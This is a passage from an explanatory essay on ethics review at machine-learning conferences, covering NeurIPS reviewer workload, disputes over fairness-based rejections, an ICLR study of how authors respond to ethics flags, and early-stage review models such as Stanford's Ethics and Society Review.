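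Shilton's doubt applies mainly to the technical reviewers, since NeurIPS recruits ethics reviewers for their expertise. The mistaken flags in 2021 and 2022 are consistent with that doubt, but confusing forms explain some of them just as well. The conference's growth may be making the problem worse. The 2025 program chairs needed 20,518 reviewers for the main track, and warned that recruiting so many brings in less experienced people and that reviewers may not be qualified to review papers on new topics.

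The ethics reviewers' expertise didn't always match the concerns flagged either. In 2021, 92 of the 105 reviewers could assess bias and fairness, a concern in 34 papers. Only 13 had expertise in legal compliance, which came up in 28 papers. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers to papers more closely, because authors tend to dismiss criticism that they think rests on a misunderstanding. The researchers base this on interviews with only three ICLR authors, who were talking about peer review in general.

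The organizers have mostly responded with clearer instructions. Bengio and colleagues recommended training for technical reviewers and an automatic search early in the process. In 2022 reviewers asked for worked examples, a required text box for explaining a flag, and "office hours" with the ethics chairs. By 2024 the list of areas for ethics review no longer included research integrity. That year NeurIPS also told ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim to "validate or disprove", and that they could conclude there was no concern. These changes are sensible, but the organizers didn't repeat the 2021 measurements of agreement in their later reports, so it's unclear whether the changes worked.

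### The reviewers' workload

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 452 ethics reviews in 2021. Even if each had taken a full working day, the total would be about two years of one person's work. Impact statements in 2020 would have taken authors more than twice as long, at an hour per statement. Ethics review is a small share of the conference's effort. In 2024 there were 377 ethics reviewers, compared with 13,640 technical reviewers in the main track alone.

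The work falls on few people, though, and at short notice. In 2021, each ethics reviewer had four or five papers on average. They didn't officially have to read the papers in full, but found that they needed to, because the pointers in the authors' checklists weren't enough to tell whether the authors had thought about the ethical issues. Bengio and colleagues noted that separate sections on limitations and social impact would make the job easier. But the conference had just stopped requiring the impact section, which shifted some of the effort from authors to ethics reviewers.

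Recruitment has had trouble keeping pace with the number of flagged papers. In 2022 the chairs invited 328 people and 128 agreed. An open call in 2023 brought in 396, plus 76 volunteers for emergency reviews, and there were 1.3 flagged papers per regular ethics reviewer. In 2024 the number of flagged papers nearly doubled, the pool shrank slightly, and the ratio rose to 2.5, about the same as in 2021. Under the 2024 guidelines, main-track ethics reviewers had 12 days to read up to five papers thoroughly. In 2026 the main review period overlapped with ICML, which many of the same people attend, and NeurIPS warned emergency reviewers that requests could arrive at any time over a further three weeks.

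Part of this workload comes from the organizers' decision in 2021 to send every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those with little chance of acceptance, because they wanted all authors to learn from the comments. Authors replied to 31% of the reviews, which is a low rate for a process meant to be educational, though some of the others may have learned something without replying.

Other conferences screen flagged papers before sending them for full ethics review. For ICLR 2023, five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and passed on only those that needed ethical expertise. The ethics committee reviewed at least 20 in detail, giving priority to papers with better technical scores. At the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language technology, reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs sent 75 for full review.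 ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) list the decisions on 56 papers, only one of which was found to have no issue.

Screening on that scale would spare NeurIPS ethics reviewers most of the mistaken flags. But a few chairs would decide, often after a quick look, which concerns never reach a specialist, and the screening would not catch problems in papers that no one flagged.

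## Does ethics review have too much power over research, or too little?

In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, a retired computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that it was "alarming" for NeurIPS to reject papers after ethics reviews. GeekWire reported that he asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias, and since when it was a conference's business to police the ethics of technical papers. Other critics think ethics review comes too late and has too little force to change what researchers do.

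### Domingos's objection

Domingos criticized the clause in the 2020 call that let the program chairs reject a paper for creating or reinforcing "unfair bias", however good the science. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture*, he described it as an ideological litmus test for publication. He found the clause on work whose main purpose is harm or injury less controversial. People with very different politics can usually agree on whether a paper is meant to help someone hurt people, but often disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair.

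Domingos argued in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020) that a credit-scoring system required to accept equal numbers of men and women may turn down better-qualified applicants, and that a parole system required to release white and Black prisoners in proportion may free more dangerous people. He concluded that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding bias in favor of particular groups.

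Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who argue for more ethical oversight in *ESR*, point out that there are several mathematical definitions of fairness and that a system generally can't satisfy them all at once. A reviewer who calls a paper's bias "unfair" has in effect chosen one definition, perhaps for political reasons. If most reviewers choose the same one, the conference could reject sound research that uses another. The blogger behind *The Ethics Board*, who didn't object to ethics review itself, also worried about rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask".

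Other parts of Domingos's case are weaker. He argued that learning algorithms are only formulas and can't be racist or sexist. But he granted that data can be biased, and the 2020 clause covered data. He also wrote that NeurIPS had made most papers subject to review by an ethics board, but the ethics reviewers saw 13 papers.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked skills in qualitative research and wouldn't admit it. She wrote that qualitative methods have their own rigor and that ethical assessment can be "generalizable and sustainable". This is a fair answer to the view that ethics is only a matter of taste, but even a rigorous reviewer still has to choose among contested definitions.

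The leaders of the University of Washington's Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering wrote that potential harm "does not necessarily negate the value of a given line of research", but that no researcher should be excused from considering it. They wanted the field to support different ways of countering harm. Their statement is a better argument for asking authors to think about impact than for rejecting papers. The debate also became a personal quarrel on Twitter. The school objected to Domingos's language, and he accused it of giving in to a mob.

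NeurIPS has since changed the wording. Under the current code, authors should consider any biases they suspect in their models or data and look for them. A reviewer can check whether authors did that without settling what is fair. But the conference may reject work that violates the code. The code also "strongly" discourages any work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, speech or health, and reviewers could read that passage very broadly.

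### What happened to flagged papers

In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Of those 13 papers, the program chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. The four rejections were fewer than one in 2,000 of the more than 9,400 submissions, but nearly a third of the papers that the ethics reviewers saw. Since all 13 had strong technical reviews, the four were probably rejected on ethical grounds. In their account, the organizers didn't identify the four papers or give the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether politics played any part.

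Rejections were rarer the next year, although far more papers went to ethics reviewers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the program chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. They conditionally accepted eight others, all of which met the conditions. The new Datasets and Benchmarks track also rejected one paper, partly for ethical reasons.

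In 2022 the ethics chairs found 25 dataset papers with serious problems and four with problems so severe that they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues don't report. The NeurIPS account of 2023 gives no outcomes for that year's flagged papers.

Most of the problems the organizers list have little to do with party politics. In 2021 they included withdrawn datasets, missing consent, mistreated crowdworkers, and researchers publishing attacks on public systems without first telling the operators. In 2022 the dataset papers raised questions of privacy, data storage and web scraping. The 2021 list also included papers "uncritically emphasising explicitly harmful applications, such as police profiling", which is closer to what Domingos feared. Some researchers would dispute that such work is harmful. Nothing in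 the published accounts suggests that the chairs rejected a paper for this reason, but the accounts don't rule it out.

In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265 flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 68 of them instead of about 42. The single rejection on ethical grounds explains very little of that gap.

Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, against 20% of submissions overall. Leaving out withdrawn papers, roughly 23% of flagged papers were accepted, against 32% overall, so withdrawals don't explain the gap either. A more likely reason is that weak papers attracted flags. Many of the papers flagged for poor presentation or suspected plagiarism would have failed anyway. A flag may still have put off the other reviewers or persuaded some authors to give up. To find out, the organizers would have to compare flagged and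 unflagged papers with similar technical scores, which Bengio and colleagues don't report doing.

Rejection counts also omit research that nobody attempted. A doctoral student who expects trouble over a paper on predicting reoffending might choose another topic or another conference. Domingos thought public attacks on well-known researchers would frighten junior ones most. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but found it hard to disagree with Domingos about the attacks and the refusal to allow free exchange of ideas.

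A handful of rejections a year could mean that ethics review deters nobody, or that it deters so many researchers that few risky papers are submitted. Supporters of the process have the same problem, because they can't count the harmful projects that researchers may have dropped. A survey of what researchers had abandoned, and why, would give either side better evidence.

### What authors do after a flag

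Critics who find the process weak point out that ethics reviewers can't reject a paper and read it only after the authors have collected the data and run the experiments. Nishi and colleagues studied what authors do after a flagged paper isn't accepted. They used ICLR, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, whereas NeurIPS releases rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The researchers found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag among 47,893 submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a database of scholarly papers for later versions, allowing for new titles and coauthors, then read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each resubmission, they compared the parts of the two versions relevant to the original concern.

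| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The method, the procedure or both | 76 | 17% |

The substantial changes, made in 76 papers, included removing information that identified people, obtaining consent, adding safety evaluations and restricting access to data.

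The 25 full review histories suggest why such changes were uncommon. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. The team invited all 25 corresponding authors to an interview, and three accepted. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared review to a "coin flip". The third had recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation but still said the main criticism was about presentation.

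The finding that 83% of authors did not change the research itself probably makes flags look less effective than they are. Some flags are mistaken. If ICLR's were wrong at the 35% rate estimated for NeurIPS in 2021, about 156 of the 446 papers had nothing to fix. That would account for most of the 217 unchanged papers, and excluding the mistaken flags would raise the share with substantial changes from 17% to about 26%. In other cases, the reviewer may have wanted only new wording, since ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly asked for more text.

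Many of the ICLR papers probably never reached an ethics specialist either, since ICLR has screened flagged papers and sent on only some of them. For those papers, the study measures how authors respond to a technical reviewer's remark, which may carry less weight than two expert reviews.

The researchers acknowledge that they missed projects abandoned because of a flag, where the flag's effect would have been greatest. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, though many of those may be unpublished or hard to match rather than abandoned. The sample also leaves out accepted papers, over which a conference has more influence. But the study could also overstate the effect of flags, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

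NeurIPS has published no comparable study of its own authors. The closest figure is from 2021, when authors responded to 31% of ethics reviews. Timing may have lowered that share, because the ethics reviews became available only after the initial response period.

### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues recommend above all that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would confidentially state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern, while the technical reviewers and area chair would learn nothing about the earlier review or where it took place.

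NeurIPS has tried something similar for rejections in general. According to NeurIPS, authors in 2020 had to declare whether another venue had rejected the paper in the previous 12 months and summarize what they had changed since. Area chairs could pass this on to reviewers. AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020) notes that such rules risk biasing reviewers against a paper, so the secrecy in the newer proposal is a sensible precaution. But mistaken flags would still follow authors from one conference to the next, and ethics reviewers, who are already short of time, would have to deal with them again.

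### Reviewing research before it begins

With disclosure, the first ethics review would still come at the end of the project. IRBs review projects earlier, but in the United States they deal with risks to the people being studied, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Much AI research involves no human subjects, so IRBs never review it.

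Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant program must describe the risks to society and explain how their design will reduce them. The second requirement came later, after early applicants named risks but argued they were unlikely. At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal the program wants to fund, and the program releases no money until the review is complete.

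In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One team planned AI tutors designed to keep students enrolled for the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutors might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway, at the expense of poorer students with high dropout rates. The team promised to consult experts on educational equity and to test how well the tutors worked for different groups. A conference reviewer could have raised the same concern only after the tutors were built.

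Early review doesn't always change a project so deeply. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, an ability that an oppressive employer could abuse. After a meeting and a written exchange, they promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper from the project, which a NeurIPS ethics reviewer might also have asked for.

When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the small-grant teams, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports from 23 of the 35 projects. Nobody measured the researchers' habits beforehand, and a few had applied to the program because it included an ethics review. The process also doesn't apply to researchers who get their funding elsewhere, including those at companies.

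A conference could ask for its own early ethics submission, as Nishi and colleagues suggest. Computer security researchers have already considered offering ethics advice earlier. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people about ethics review at the field's four leading conferences. Three junior researchers wanted to consult ethics committees while planning their work, but at least four senior ones thought the committees couldn't cope. One such service had closed for lack of interest. An interviewee suspected that the people who most needed advice were the least likely to ask for it.

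### How security conferences use rejection

Ethics committees at security conferences, where they exist, can only make recommendations, and the program chairs decide, as at NeurIPS. The interviewees generally thought the power to reject papers was essential, because otherwise people willing to act unethically would have no reason to stop, but they saw rejection as a last resort. A team that forgot to warn a company about a security flaw can often correct that during the review, but it can't undo the mistreatment of participants.

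USENIX Security, one of the four, was stricter about paperwork than NeurIPS. It made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. The threat of rejection got authors to write something, and some interviewees said it made them think harder about ethics. Others copied phrases from earlier papers or had a language model write the section. A former program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

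Rejection doesn't always keep a paper out of print. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Some conferences have instead published disputed work with a warning on the first page. The networking conference SIGCOMM did so in 2015 with a study of internet censorship that used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. Prunkl and colleagues took this as a sign that a conference's oversight is weaker when its community hasn't agreed on the rules. The security researchers were divided on such warnings, which may discourage similar work but may also suggest that good enough results excuse bad conduct.

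### The organizers' defense

The people who run ethics review at NeurIPS have described it as a way to educate authors, never as a barrier. Bengio and colleagues called it "educational, not prohibitive" and wanted to prompt reflection without policing submissions. Luccioni and colleagues also preferred to teach authors about possible harms rather than penalize them. In a 2020 Nature story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things".

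Ethics review is mostly advisory, which answers much of Domingos's complaint because such a process is poorly suited to censorship. This is a weaker answer to critics who think ethics review has too little power. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors improved their papers significantly after ethics reviews, but if the process is meant to educate authors, they should apply what they learned to later versions and projects. In the ICLR study, some concessions didn't last until the next submission.

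The organizers' more practical reason for not requiring IRB approval from everyone is that access to such boards varies greatly between countries. A strict rule would exclude some researchers because of where they work, regardless of their conduct. Under the current code, authors should follow their institution's process if it has one, and can otherwise use an equivalent informal review, for example by colleagues. This is fairer to authors, but review by colleagues may be less independent.

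Luccioni and colleagues also argued that NeurIPS had influence beyond its own papers. They wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched similar internal reviews and cited the conference's process as an impetus. Bernstein and colleagues, the Stanford team, described a smaller role for NeurIPS. They called requirements like the conference's worthwhile but criticized them for coming at the end of the research. They said their inspiration came from Microsoft's research ethics program, which dates from 2013, seven years before NeurIPS began ethics review. Luccioni and colleagues may have been referring to a later Microsoft effort.
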